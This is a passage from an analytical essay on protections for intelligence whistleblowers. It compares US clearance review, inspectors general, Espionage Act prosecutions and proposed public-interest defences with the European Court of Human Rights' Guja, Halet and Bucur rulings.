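The courts have also limited their own role. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court largely left security clearance decisions to the executive branch. The FBI later revoked Jason Lee's clearance after he failed three polygraph tests, and then dismissed him. Lee said the revocation was based on his race, national origin and protected speech. In *Jason Lee v. Merrick Garland* (2024), a federal appeals court held that *Egan* barred review of these claims, including the constitutional ones. Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied*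 (2026) reports that another appeals court relied on *Egan* in April 2026 to reject a claim of retaliation for complaints about disability discrimination. The same rule would probably defeat the analyst's lawsuit, although neither case involved a surveillance complaint.

The usual argument for *Egan* is that judges can't predict who will betray a secret. That is a good reason not to let them grant clearances, but a weaker reason to stop them asking whether an agency revoked one as a punishment. In *Whistleblower Advocates to Congress Overturn Navy v Egan* (2023), the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calls on Congress to let courts review clearance decisions.

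### Drake, Binney and their colleagues

Thomas Drake, William Binney and two colleagues complained about Trailblazer, the NSA's costly failed system, before Directive 19 or the 2014 statutes existed. This should have been a relatively easy case for the authorised channels, because an auditor can examine a wasteful contract without deciding whether a secret programme is legal. Yet according to Human Rights Watch, the four faced retaliation and later became suspects in the leak investigation over the wiretapping story in *The New York Times*.

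The investigators may not have been punishing them for their complaints, since anyone looking for the newspaper's source would naturally start with people who knew the NSA's systems and had criticised the agency. But employees still have a reason not to complain, because a lawful complaint can make them early suspects when somebody else leaks.

The later reforms would have only partly helped the four. Section 3234 would now forbid the NSA to demote them for their complaints, but it wouldn't clearly forbid a leak investigation. It lists demotions, transfers, poor evaluations and other significant changes in working conditions, but not investigations. DeVine notes that the equivalent law for the armed forces does count a retaliatory investigation as a reprisal. The Inspector General of the Intelligence Community must normally keep a complainant's name secret, but may give it to the Justice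 Department official who decides whether to prosecute. The duty of secrecy doesn't bind a member of Congress or a journalist who learns the name.

### The 2019 complaint about Ukraine

In August 2019 an intelligence employee filed a complaint alleging that President Trump had pressed the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, during a telephone call to investigate Joe Biden, then a presidential candidate, and Biden's son. Michael Atkinson, the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, decided within the 14 days that the complaint was credible and an urgent concern. He reasoned that protecting US elections from foreign interference was part of the intelligence agencies' work.

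The acting director of national intelligence, Joseph Maguire, did not forward the complaint within seven days. He consulted White House lawyers, who told him that much of it was covered by executive privilege, the president's claimed right to keep some communications from Congress. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel then advised that the complaint was not an urgent concern, because the president is not a member of the intelligence community and his call was not an intelligence activity. Executive branch lawyers were therefore advising on whether Congress should receive an accusation against the president.

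The Justice Department's reading had some basis, because the statute concerned intelligence activities under the director's authority, not every offence an intelligence employee hears about. But Atkinson told the House committee that earlier directors had sent complaints to Congress even when the complaints did not qualify as urgent concerns. Maguire could have followed that practice without settling the dispute about the definition, although he would still have faced the claim of privilege.

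Atkinson bypassed Maguire by using a separate provision, which requires the inspector general to tell the committees about an unresolved disagreement with the director. Maguire forwarded the complaint on 25 September, thirty days after Atkinson's letter to him and only after the White House had released a record of the call. The complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. Trump removed Atkinson in April 2020.

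Defenders of the official channels can fairly call this a success, since a complaint about the president reached Congress and had serious consequences. But that took an inspector general willing to defy his superior, and the complaint concerned a call whose contents the White House could publish. A president could much more easily insist on secrecy if the complaint were about an interception programme.

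Congress responded in 2022 by giving inspectors general "sole authority" within the executive branch to decide what is an urgent concern. It also dropped the requirement that complaints to Atkinson's office involve matters under the director's authority. These changes should prevent another argument over the definition, but a president can still claim privilege, and employees still have no direct route to Congress when a director misses the seven-day deadline.

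### Inspectors general since 2025

The 2022 reform also makes the choice of inspector general more important. Only the president can remove the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, and he must give the intelligence committees detailed reasons 30 days in advance. Any acting replacement must come from an inspector general's office, so the president can't simply install a political aide. But the inspector general works under the director's general supervision. The director can stop an investigation to protect vital national security interests, but must explain the decision to the committees within seven days.

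According to *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026), Trump has fired nearly 20 inspectors general across the government, and in 2025 his administration froze funding for the council that coordinates their offices. In January 2025 he dismissed Robert Storch, the Defense Department's inspector general, whose office receives urgent concerns from NSA employees.

Later that year, good-government groups and lawmakers from both parties warned that the administration's actions would discourage whistleblowing (Newhouse, 2025, *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence*). By August 2026, *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* (Katz and Alms, 2026) had described cancelled reports, deleted pages and mass firings, and concluded that the government was getting less oversight.

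The analyst has to decide whether to file before she knows how the inspector general will treat her, and she has more reason to worry now that the president has removed so many inspectors general across the government. A new inspector general may be honest and still hesitate to do what Atkinson did. But the dismissals don't show that any inspector general has suppressed a surveillance complaint.

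### Should the accused agency control the route?

One argument for the official channels is that they keep classified information secret. ODNI's *Introducing IC Whistleblowing* describes lawful whistleblowing as giving "the right information to the right people". The analyst may have seen only part of the programme, and an inspector general has a legal right to the records she hasn't seen. If a judge approved the interception, she has revealed nothing to a foreign government by asking. If she is right, the committees can question officials in closed session and cut off the programme's funding. DeVine adds that employees who trust the process are more likely to use it and less likely to disclose classified information elsewhere.

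The record gives intelligence employees limited grounds for trust. Between 1999 and 2009 they filed ten complaints under the 1998 Act, by ODNI's count, and inspectors general found four credible. Ten in a decade is very few for the whole intelligence community, but we can't tell from the number alone whether serious wrongs were rare or employees were afraid to report them. Three of the ten complainants said they had suffered retaliation. The institutions they accused, the CIA and the Justice Department, investigated the claims and found no evidence of retaliation.

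Critics think this conflict of interest undermines the whole system. Michael German of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, has argued that a right to report without a remedy for reprisals is "no right at all". POGO's *Strengthening Protections for Intelligence Community Whistleblowers* similarly complains that the protections lack independent enforcement and the rules are very hard to use. German's phrase overstates the problem, since the 2019 complainant did get a hearing in Congress. But the critics are right about reprisals, because the agency head can reject every finding in the employee's favour and no court can intervene.

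The channels also end at the intelligence committees, and better enforcement wouldn't change that. In the case of the telephone records, the committees already knew about the programme, so an employee could have used a complaint to register an objection with them but not to inform the public. The authorised route is therefore much better suited to a programme that an agency is hiding from its overseers than to one they have accepted in secret.

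For a hidden programme, the inspector general's review is worth keeping because it can catch an employee's mistakes. The agency head's role is harder to defend. The head has no right to stop a credible complaint and could send comments to the committees separately, so in practice this step mainly gives the accused agency a chance to delay. Congress could let the employee go straight to the committees after the seven days without making any secret public. The executive branch would probably resist. It has long maintained, the Congressional Research Service notes, that agency officials may control what their employees disclose to Congress, and the courts have at times been reluctant to settle the question.

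## Can someone who leaks to the press argue the public interest in a US court?

If the NSA analyst's complaint fails and she gives her evidence to a newspaper, she can't defend herself in court by arguing that the public needed to see it, because the Espionage Act contains no public interest defence. *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (Mulligan and Elsea, 2023) reports that no defendant had ever been acquitted because the public interest justified the leak. The argument has a better chance with prosecutors deciding whether to charge her, a judge passing sentence or a president considering clemency.

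### What prosecutors must prove

Prosecutors usually charge leakers under Section 793 of Title 18 of the US Code. Subsection (d) applies to someone who has the material lawfully, such as an analyst reading a file at work. Subsection (e) applies to someone who has it without authorisation, such as the same analyst after she takes the file home. Under the text in the U.S. Code's *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*, a conviction for leaking under either subsection requires proof that:

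- the defendant had a document or other information relating to the national defence;
- if the charge concerns information rather than a document, the defendant had reason to believe that it could help someone injure the United States or give an advantage to a foreign nation;
- the defendant willfully gave it to someone not entitled to receive it.

Both subsections also punish people who keep such material instead of handing it back. The maximum for each offence is ten years in prison.

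Congress added Section 798 in the early 1950s to protect communications intelligence, which the U.S. Code defines as all procedures and methods used to intercept communications and extract information from them. The section makes it a crime, again with a maximum of ten years in prison, to knowingly and willfully publish classified information about these activities or give it to an unauthorised person. Prosecutors must show that the information was classified, but not that the disclosure could injure anyone. There is an exception for information that a congressional committee lawfully demands, but none for newspapers.

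Suppose the analyst gives a reporter a three-page description of her agency's unlawful email interception, and prosecutors charge her under both sections. An interception programme is a communications intelligence activity whether or not it is legal. It probably also relates to the national defence, which the Supreme Court called a "generic concept of broad connotations" in 1941. The reporter has no clearance, so he isn't entitled to the document. The remaining requirement is that the analyst acted "willfully", which depends on what she knew and intended, not why she did it. She meant to hand over the document, and she had signed an agreement not to.

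Public benefit is not on this list, so a judge can exclude evidence about it as irrelevant. If the analyst testifies that she wanted voters to know, she also confirms that she gave the document away on purpose. The jury could still acquit her out of sympathy, but her lawyer could not openly ask it to. *In the Public's Interest* (2013) applied Section 793(d) to Snowden and concluded that his conduct almost certainly met its requirements, regardless of his motives or how little harm he had done.

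### Possible injury and the secrecy stamp

The leading case concerns Samuel Morison, a US Navy intelligence analyst who in 1984 took three satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier from a colleague's desk. He cut off the secrecy markings and sent the pictures to *Jane's Defence Weekly*, a British magazine he hoped would hire him. He argued on appeal that Congress had meant Section 793 for spies, not for people who leak to the press. The Fourth Circuit rejected this argument in *United States v. Morison* (1988) because the section applies to "whoever" passes defence information to a person not entitled to it. Section 794 separately covers passing secrets to foreign governments and allows life imprisonment or, in some cases, death.

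The Act distinguishes between people who disclose secrets according to who receives them, so the frequent complaint that it treats whistleblowers like spies is partly unfair. Nathan Laatsch, a Defense Intelligence Agency employee, pleaded guilty in August 2026 to trying to pass secrets to a foreign government (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence agency employee pleads guilty to trying to share classified info*). An analyst who goes to a newspaper doesn't normally risk the penalties for that crime. But Section 793 doesn't distinguish between someone who leaks to the press to expose a crime and someone who, like Morison, does so because he wants a job.

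Prosecutors do not have to prove that a leak did actual damage. Under *Morison*, they must show the jury that disclosure was at least "potentially damaging" to the United States or useful to a foreign government. Morison's witnesses said the photographs contained nothing that could harm the country or help the Soviet Union, but the government's witnesses disagreed, and the jury convicted him. A leaker can therefore argue that a disclosure was harmless, but not that it did more good than harm. Even the argument about harmlessness has limits, because the foreign government that benefits does not have to be hostile. For example, the disclosure that the NSA had bugged the European Union's offices was presumably useful to the European Union.

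Section 793 doesn't formally require the information to be classified, and the jury doesn't have to treat classification as conclusive. But Mulligan and Elsea note that courts seem to defer to the executive branch on what counts as defence information. In the 2012 case of John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer, a judge held that the government could largely rely on classification to show that a trained official had reason to believe a disclosure was potentially damaging. That inference is generous to the government if half of all classified information is overclassified, as a former overseer of classification testified. The agency whose programme the analyst exposed therefore supplies much of the proof against her, especially under Section 798, where classification is part of the offence.

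### The First Amendment argument

Leakers have a plausible constitutional argument. The First Amendment protects speech about the government above almost anything else, but the Espionage Act punishes such speech without weighing its value. Morison made a version of this argument and lost. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Appellate Ct. Op., United States v. Morison* (1988), the court also rejected his claims that the provisions were too vague and too broad. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Morison (4th Cir.)* explains that the judges treated the case as one about the theft of government property.

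The argument is weak for insiders mainly because the government gave them access to the information on condition that they kept it secret. The Supreme Court has been willing to enforce such conditions. In 1980 it upheld a requirement that a former CIA officer submit his writing for review. In 2006 it rejected the free-speech claim of a public employee who suffered retaliation for criticising misconduct in a prosecution. Neither decision was about imprisoning someone for telling a newspaper about a crime, so they don't fully answer Morison's argument. But the Supreme Court declined to hear his case, and the Fourth Circuit's ruling still binds federal trial courts in Maryland, Virginia and North Carolina, where prosecutors have brought several of the main leak cases.

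Journalists are in a much stronger position than their sources. Jameel Jaffer of the Knight First Amendment Institute observes that a source may go to prison for disclosing a secret while the reporter who publishes it wins a Pulitzer Prize. As of 2023, the government had never prosecuted a traditional news organisation for publishing a leak. It had, however, charged Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, who pleaded guilty to a conspiracy charge in 2024.

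### What happened to five leakers

Until this century, Morison was the only person convicted under the Act for giving secrets to the press. The Obama administration then charged eight people for leaks to the press, and the first Trump administration charged five, by the Knight First Amendment Institute's count.

| Defendant | Disclosure at issue | Main charges | Outcome | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
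| Samuel Morison | Satellite photographs, to *Jane's Defence Weekly* | Sections 793(d) and (e), theft | Convicted by a jury in 1985 | Two years; pardoned in 2001 |
| Thomas Drake | NSA documents kept at home, in an inquiry into leaks to *The Baltimore Sun* | Section 793(e), obstruction, false statements | Pleaded guilty in 2011 to misusing a government computer, a misdemeanour | One year's probation and community service |
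| Chelsea Manning | Military reports and diplomatic cables, to WikiLeaks | Espionage Act, theft, aiding the enemy | Convicted by a military court in 2013, but not of aiding the enemy | 35 years; commuted in 2017 |
| Reality Winner | An NSA report on Russian cyberattacks, to *The Intercept* | Section 793(e) | Pleaded guilty in 2018 | 63 months |
| Daniel Hale | Documents on drone strikes, to a reporter | Sections 793 and 798, theft | Pleaded guilty in 2021 to one count under Section 793 | 45 months |

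Three of the five pleaded guilty. Defendants have less reason to go to trial when their best argument is inadmissible, which may help explain why so few courts have examined the law.

Drake's case came closest to an acquittal. Prosecutors dropped the Espionage Act charges after withdrawing some of their evidence to avoid revealing it in court, not because anyone decided that he had served the public. By then he had spent years under investigation and prosecution. Benkler treats the case as an example of "punishment by process", in which defendants pay hundreds of thousands of dollars and accept a demeaning plea bargain even if they did nothing wrong.

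### Where public benefit has counted

Prosecutors can take public benefit into account by not bringing charges. Benkler names Thomas Tamm and Russ Tice as sources for the *New York Times* story on warrantless wiretapping, and neither faced prosecution. Christopher Pyle, who revealed in 1970 that the Army was spying on antiwar and civil rights activists, didn't face prosecution either. The Senate investigated the Army programme and hired him to help.

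These decisions not to prosecute don't necessarily amount to an informal public interest defence. In 1942 a naval officer, Morton Seligman, leaked decoded Japanese messages to a reporter. The leak exposed no wrongdoing and could have revealed to Japan that the Navy was reading its codes, yet the government didn't prosecute him either. Prosecutors may decline a case because a trial would reveal more secrets or because the evidence is weak, and they seldom have to explain their decisions.

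At sentencing, a judge may consider why the defendant leaked and what the public learned. *The Intercept* used documents from Hale to report that many people killed in US drone strikes were not terrorists and that the government counted bystanders as combatants. The judge told Hale that he was not being punished for speaking out about the strikes and could have done so without taking documents. His sentence was far below the ten-year maximum but nearly twice as long as Morison's, even though the photographs Morison leaked exposed no misconduct by the US government.

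People who disclosed secrets to recipients outside the press have sometimes received lighter sentences than those who leaked to the press. Lawrence Franklin, a Pentagon official, gave information about Iran policy to lobbyists for a pro-Israel group. According to Benkler, his thirteen-year sentence was reduced to ten months of house arrest. In December 2026, John Bolton, a former national security adviser to President Trump, received six months in prison for sending classified information to relatives (Associated Press, *Ex-Trump national security adviser Bolton gets 6 months in prison*, 2026). These cases differ in many ways, including how sensitive the information was, so they can't show that judges punish people for making information public, but they do suggest that a disclosure's benefit to the public is a poor predictor of the sentence.

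Presidents have also granted clemency to leakers for reasons that did not require them to decide whether the leak was justified. President Clinton pardoned Morison largely because Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan objected that the government had enforced the Espionage Act erratically. President Obama defended commuting Manning's sentence by saying that thirty-five years was disproportionate to what other leakers had received.

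The executive branch makes all of these choices except the sentence, though prosecutors recommend one. Jaffer argues that this produces unprincipled results, because the executive is exposed to political pressure and badly placed to judge the value of disclosures of its own misconduct. It is hard to find a principle under which Seligman and Tamm should have gone free and Hale should have gone to prison, which supports his argument.

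### The prosecutions of 2026

Prosecutors continue to bring these cases. In April 2026 they charged Courtney Williams, an Army veteran, in North Carolina with giving classified material to a journalist, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026). The Department of Justice's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026) announced the arrest of Ian Brinksman, who worked for a CIA contractor, on 23 October.

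The FBI alleges that Brinksman opened five classified reports unrelated to his job and shared their contents with a journalist. *DOJ Accuses CIA Contractor Of Leaking To Anti-Imperialist Substack* (Gosztola, 2026) reports that the resulting articles were about Israel and the war against Iran. Investigators relied on database logs, building access records and phone records. They say that at most six people had opened the journalist's Substack page from the government facility, and that they found only Brinksman had opened all five reports and all five articles. An analyst who hopes to stay anonymous can expect her agency to have similar logs.

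The charges against Brinksman are unproved. The journalist's outlet has written that the public deserves to know about the CIA assessments it reported on, but Brinksman would struggle to use that as a defence because his case is in the Eastern District of Virginia, where *Morison* is binding.

### Benkler's public accountability defence

Benkler wants Congress to change the law so that a court must consider what the leak revealed. His defence resembles necessity, the rule that excuses someone who breaks a law to prevent a greater harm. The defendant would have to establish that:

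1. people could reasonably see the exposed conduct as a substantial violation of law, or as substantial systemic error, incompetence or malfeasance;
2. she took reasonable steps to limit the harm;
3. she used a channel reasonably likely to inform the public.

The government could then defeat the defence by showing, with clear and convincing evidence (a demanding standard), that the disclosure threatened specific, imminent and substantial harm that outweighed the expected benefits. The defence would cover every charge arising from the leak, including theft, so prosecutors couldn't avoid it by leaving out Espionage Act charges. Journalists could use it too.

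The analyst who leaked three pages about unlawful email interception would have a strong defence. Benkler lists surveillance among the subjects on which courts should presume that a disclosure was reasonable. She would need to show that intercepting Americans' emails without court approval looked illegal, not that it was. A bad motive wouldn't defeat her claim, because the defence mainly concerns the government's conduct. Morison would fail even if he sincerely wanted to persuade Americans to spend more on the Navy, because photographs of a Soviet ship don't expose wrongdoing by the US government.

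She could also meet the second requirement by removing the names of targets and technical details before giving the pages to an experienced newspaper. Posting them unedited on a public website would meet the third requirement but not the second. A leaker who hands over a whole archive would rely mainly on the newspaper to be careful. Benkler testified at Manning's trial that WikiLeaks had looked like a suitable recipient in early 2010, so his standard for recipients is not especially strict.

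The government would then have to show specific harm, for example with evidence that the article endangered a named person. Embarrassment would not count, nor would anger abroad at the wrongdoing itself, since otherwise exposing the worst abuses would be the hardest to defend. Because the leak concerns surveillance, Benkler would require danger "of the highest order", and even then would excuse the leaker if she had taken reasonable steps to reduce it.

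Under Benkler's proposed defence, later events could help a leaker show that the disclosure was in the public interest. A court ruling that the programme was unlawful would prove this conclusively, as would a new law passed in response. A ruling that a higher court later reversed would still create a presumption in the leaker's favour. The 2015 decision against the telephone records programme, or the USA Freedom Act, would therefore settle the question for Snowden's leak of the Verizon order. Benkler would also create a presumption from opinion polls or large petitions, which seems a mistake because a misleading story about a lawful programme can produce a large petition too.

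The larger difficulty with Benkler's defence is that one important document could excuse the release of many unrelated ones, because he would let the seriousness of the exposed wrong outweigh other weaknesses in the leaker's case, especially in limiting harm. Congress could prevent this by making the court apply the test separately to each document in the charges.

### Thoelecke's narrower version

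Thoelecke (2026), in *The Public Interest Defense*, adopts Benkler's framework and his list of presumptively reasonable subjects. Unlike Benkler, Thoelecke would also require the leaker to show that she exhausted the internal channels or that using them would have been futile.

The analyst who complained to an inspector general and waited for months would probably meet the requirement in Thoelecke's version. An analyst who went straight to a newspaper about a programme hidden from Congress would probably fail, even if the programme was plainly illegal, because the intelligence committees might have stopped it. Snowden could argue that complaining internally about the telephone records would have been futile, because the committees and a secret court already knew about them. Thoelecke's version is therefore better at separating abuses that overseers might correct from policies they have accepted.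 But much depends on how a court defines futility. If an analyst has to prove that her own inspector general would have ignored her, she will rarely have the evidence.

Thoelecke also wants to adopt press protections and an intent requirement from the Espionage Act Reform Act, a bill that members of both parties reintroduced in 2022. The bill would make prosecutors prove a specific intent to harm US security or help a foreign government. That requirement would not apply to people with security clearances who have signed nondisclosure agreements, which means nearly every insider who leaks. Thoelecke criticises this exclusion but doesn't say whether the new proposal would keep it. Without the exclusion, the proposal would no longer be narrow, because a conscientious leaker could win simply because she meant no harm, and would seldom need to use the public interest defence or meet its condition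 about internal channels.

### Is such a defence workable?

George Croner, formerly the NSA's principal litigation counsel, thinks a public interest defence would be unwise and unworkable. The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law published his argument, *The Assange case shows that a "public interest" defense to unauthorized disclosures*, but did not adopt it as its official view.

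Croner argues that Congress deliberately left out a public interest defence. Section 798 made publishing communications intelligence a crime, with no such exception. Congress also exempted properly classified records from the Freedom of Information Act and created separate channels for whistleblowers. This is a good argument against judges inventing a defence, but Benkler and Thoelecke are asking Congress to create one. Congress also wrote Section 798 when the government hardly ever prosecuted people who leaked to the press, so we can infer little from the missing exception about whether it would approve of the prosecutions since 2001.

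He also objects that words like "reasonable" and "substantial" are too vague and would draw judges into security decisions they are poorly equipped to make. Vagueness alone isn't a strong objection, since juries apply a standard of reasonable belief in self-defence cases and the existing protections for intelligence employees use one too. Under *Morison*, juries already decide whether a disclosure was potentially damaging. The harder question is whether judges are competent to weigh the harm against the public benefit, and it arises for every institution that might decide.

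Croner's most serious objection concerns graymail, in which a defendant pressures the government to drop a case by threatening to reveal more secrets at trial. He imagines a programme that secretly taps undersea cables in a foreign country's waters and incidentally collects some Americans' messages, under rules approved by the attorney general. An insider leaks it, and the foreign government takes countermeasures. At trial the insider claims to have served the public, so the US government has to reveal more about the programme to rebut the claim. A second foreign government follows the trial and protects its own cables.

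The leak causes the first of these losses with or without a new defence, so only the second counts against the defence. Graymail also happens under present law, as the withdrawn evidence in Drake's case shows. Still, Croner is right that the defence would give defendants a reason to demand far more secret evidence, including what the programme achieved and who else it targeted. Benkler's procedure could make this worse. He wants trials to stay mostly public, and he would normally have the judge dismiss the charges if the government withholds relevant material without strong proof that releasing it would cause imminent harm.

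A judge could reduce the problem by deciding in private, before trial, whether the leaked documents could reasonably be seen as exposing serious wrongdoing. Croner's insider might well fail that test, since the programme had a foreign target and approved rules for Americans' messages. The analyst would pass, because her three pages describe the interception of Americans' emails without court approval. The government might then have to choose between revealing more and abandoning the case. If a court has already ruled publicly that the programme was illegal, the government has less left to reveal about the wrongdoing, and the dispute is mostly about harm.

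Opponents also worry that a defence would encourage more leaks. Jaffer replies that a leaker who misjudges the balance would face the same prison sentence as today, and that even one who judges it correctly would have to pay for a trial and risk an unsympathetic jury. He compares the defence to self-defence, which nobody thinks weakens the law against murder. He also thinks a public-interest defence would reward care, since leakers who redact documents currently get no credit for it at trial.

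His reply is persuasive about the average employee but less so about the one who leaks. Many employees with security clearance may know about the same programme, and the one most likely to disclose it is the one who most overestimates the benefit or underestimates the harm. A jury can convict that person afterwards but can't make the information secret again. This is a reason to require employees to try internal channels first, as Thoelecke proposes, because an inspector general may correct their misjudgement before anything is published.

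Congress could instead keep the rules for conviction and change only sentencing. Thoelecke describes a proposal by the law professors Heidi Kitrosser and David Schulz under which judges would consider whether the information was properly classified, what it revealed, how the leaker disclosed it, what alternatives existed and whether reform followed. The government would already have its conviction, so the defendant would be less able to force it to drop the case. But the analyst would still be a felon for exposing a crime, and a judge who disliked her leak could give her the full sentence. Even this change would need more support than Congress has shown so far. The 2022 bill made little progress even though it would have left cleared employees who leak to the press as liable as before.

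## How does the European Court of Human Rights weigh a surveillance disclosure?

In *Affaire Bucur et Toma c. Roumanie* (2013), seven judges of the European Court of Human Rights unanimously held that Romania had violated an intelligence employee's rights by convicting him for a leak about telephone tapping. They objected in particular that the Romanian courts had never examined whether the taps were justified. US courts, by contrast, can refuse to hear evidence that a leak served the public.

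The Court, in Strasbourg, hears complaints against the member states of the Council of Europe. The United States isn't a member, so neither Snowden nor the NSA analyst could bring a case against it there.

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression, including the freedom to receive and pass on information. A state may restrict that freedom only if the restriction has a basis in law, serves an aim listed in the article, such as national security, and is "necessary in a democratic society".

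Whistleblower cases usually depend on whether the punishment was necessary. The state must show a "pressing social need" for it and keep it in proportion to its aim. National authorities have some latitude in judging that need, but the Court has the final say on whether they went too far. It reviews what the national courts decided and can award compensation, but it can't quash a conviction itself.

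### The six Guja criteria

The Court first set out its test for whistleblowers in *Guja v. Moldova* (2008). According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Article 10 Whistle-blowing*, a guide that the Court's registry updated in February 2026, Moldova had dismissed an official of the Prosecutor General's Office for giving the press evidence of apparent government interference in criminal justice. The Court ruled in his favour. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the Grand Chamber, a panel of seventeen judges that hears the most important cases, refined the six criteria:

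1. Channel. The whistleblower should normally go first to a superior or another competent authority, and to the public only as a last resort. She may go outside at once if the internal channel is unreliable, if she is likely to face retaliation, or if the information concerns the very essence of her employer's activity.
2. Authenticity. She must check the information as carefully as the circumstances allow. If she did so, she doesn't lose protection merely because it later proves wrong.
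3. Good faith. The Court looks for a personal grievance, a hope of gain or another hidden motive, and it considers whom she chose to tell.
4. Public interest. The Court asks how much the public needed the information, taking into account what the duty of secrecy was meant to protect.
5. Detriment. The Court used to weigh only the harm to the employer. Since *Halet* it has counted all the harmful effects of the disclosure, including those on third parties.
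6. Severity of the sanction. The Court considers everything the whistleblower suffered, such as dismissal as well as prosecution, and whether the punishment would deter other people from reporting wrongdoing.

The Court examines each criterion separately and then considers them together, without ranking them. The first five largely match the conditions that philosophers set for a justified leak. The sixth concerns the state's own conduct, because the Court has to decide whether the punishment was proportionate as well as whether the leak was right. A government can therefore weaken its case by punishing too harshly.

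To qualify for this test, an insider must have learned the information through her work, owe her employer a duty of loyalty or secrecy, and normally be one of the few people who know what is happening. An intelligence employee easily meets these conditions. A contractor's employee in Snowden's position would too, because the Court looks at the actual working relationship, not the person's legal status.

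### Halet and the ranking of public interest

Raphaël Halet worked in Luxembourg for the accounting firm PwC, which obtained favourable tax rulings for multinational companies. An auditor at the firm had already copied 45,000 pages of confidential documents, and a journalist had used some of them in a television programme. In late 2012 Halet gave the same journalist sixteen more documents, including fourteen tax returns of well-known companies. The tax arrangements were legal in Luxembourg. The Luxembourg courts accepted the auditor as a whistleblower but fined Halet €1,000, reasoning that his documents contained no "essential, new and previously unknown information" and that the harm to PwC outweighed their value.

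In *Case of Halet v. Luxembourg* (2021), a seven-judge panel of the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Halet because it found that the documents were not important enough to outweigh the harm. Yurttaguel (2024), in a book on European whistleblower protection, considers that judgment at odds with the Court's earlier decisions. The Grand Chamber reversed the judgment in 2023 by twelve votes to five. It reasoned that public debates continue over time, and that people sometimes have to raise an alarm more than once before the authorities act. It also thought that ordinary taxpayers could understand a famous company's tax return more easily than a complex tax ruling.

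That reasoning helps people who leak information about surveillance. Under *Halet*, a whistleblower could rely on a document that showed how a known programme worked in practice or whom it affected. A government might argue that the document added nothing because everyone knew after June 2013 that the NSA collected data in bulk, but this would not defeat the claim.

The Grand Chamber also ranked the kinds of information that can justify a disclosure. From the greatest public interest to the least, they are:

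- unlawful acts or practices;
- acts or practices that are lawful but reprehensible;
- matters that spark a public debate about whether they harm the public interest.

Under this ranking, a whistleblower doesn't have to predict how a court will rule on a secret programme. A European employee who exposed a programme like the NSA's collection of telephone records could argue that it was at least reprehensible, or that citizens needed to debate it. A later ruling against the programme would presumably strengthen her claim.

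However, lawful surveillance can matter more to the public than unlawful surveillance. An officer who taps his former wife's telephone without permission breaks the law, but the public has more reason to know about a lawful programme that records everyone's calls. The Court allowed for this by adding that information about lawful conduct may be "particularly important". The ranking is best treated as a starting point that can be adjusted for the scale of a programme.

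Five judges objected to including matters that merely spark debate. Four of them wrote that almost anything could qualify, even a political leader's health, and that the change threatened professional secrecy. They also thought the change was unnecessary, because the companies' tax practices already counted as reprehensible. Their worry is persuasive when the secret belongs to a patient or a client, but less so when a government conceals a general policy of watching its own citizens, because those citizens are the ones it affects.

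*Halet* may also make it easier to skip the internal channels. The Grand Chamber held that when a practice is legal and part of the employer's normal activity, the employee may go directly to an outside recipient, including the press if necessary. It saw no point in Halet asking PwC to stop its ordinary business. An intelligence employee could make the same argument about a surveillance programme that her agency's leaders, a court and a legislature had approved. But PwC had no parliamentary committee overseeing it, and a government would fairly reply that a committee can reconsider a programme it approved.

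### Bucur and the eleven cassettes

In 1996 Constantin Bucur worked for the Romanian Intelligence Service (SRI) in a Bucharest unit that monitored and recorded telephone calls. His duties included checking that each interception met its conditions, such as its dates, the telephone line and the target's identity. The unit kept its register in pencil, and Bucur noticed that entries lacked details such as the target's real name, the reason for the tap or the number of the prosecutor's authorisation. The named owner of a line did not match the real subscriber. Many of the targets were journalists, politicians and businesspeople, especially after the press reported on a major scandal.

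Bucur told his colleagues and the head of his department. By his account, the head reprimanded him on the unit commander's instructions, advised him to drop the matter and reminded him that he had children to bring up. Bucur then approached a member of the parliamentary committee that oversaw the SRI, whom the judgment calls T.C. T.C. told him that a complaint to the committee would achieve nothing, because its chairman had links to the SRI's director and had delayed an inquiry into him. T.C. recommended a press conference, and on his advice Bucur took eleven cassettes of intercepted calls as proof.

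Bucur made the cassettes public on 13 May 1996 at a press conference with T.C. and members of the political party România Mare. He accused the SRI of acting as a political police force in an election year. Military prosecutors opened a case the next day. In 1998 a military court gave him a two-year suspended sentence for theft, for collecting and passing on secret information, and for disclosing information about people's private lives. Romania's Supreme Court upheld the conviction in May 2002.

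At his trial, Bucur argued that prosecutors had issued the authorisations only after his press conference, to cover up illegal taps, and that the people concerned were in any case no threat to national security. The military court obtained the authorisations and relied on them to convict him. It refused to look at the documents behind them or to question two SRI directors, because it considered this irrelevant. One of the directors had reportedly told the media that he knew of illegal tapping in the service.

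### How the Court judged Bucur's disclosure

The government argued that Bucur should have complained to the SRI's management or filed a formal complaint with the parliamentary committee. The European Court of Human Rights doubted that his superiors would have acted, because the complaint concerned their own job of assessing the grounds for the taps. Romanian law at the time also gave him no procedure for reporting misconduct.

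The Court was also unconvinced by the parliamentary route. It criticised the oversight system and held that a member of parliament who hears about irregularities in a state body must take up the matter himself rather than leave it to a private individual, especially if he sits on the committee that supervises that body. In these circumstances, going directly to the public could be justified.

The Court was right to blame T.C. for failing to act, but one politician's prediction is weak evidence that the whole committee would have done nothing. T.C. may have preferred a press conference because he and his allies could appear at it. The committee did set up a special inquiry the day after prosecutors opened their case, but only after the story was public, and the Court never learned the result. A stricter court could have required Bucur to send the committee a written complaint first. The Court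 instead protected an employee who reasonably relied on an overseer's advice. That seems fair, because secret service employees have few ways to check whether such advice is sound.

The Court found that the information was "undeniably" of public interest. Romanians had lived under close surveillance by the communist secret police, and anyone's calls might be intercepted. The disclosure concerned abuses by senior officials and the democratic foundations of the state. The Court also treated the wide media coverage as evidence of the disclosure's importance. This is its weakest reason, since a sensational but trivial story can attract just as much coverage, and the other reasons were enough to support the finding.

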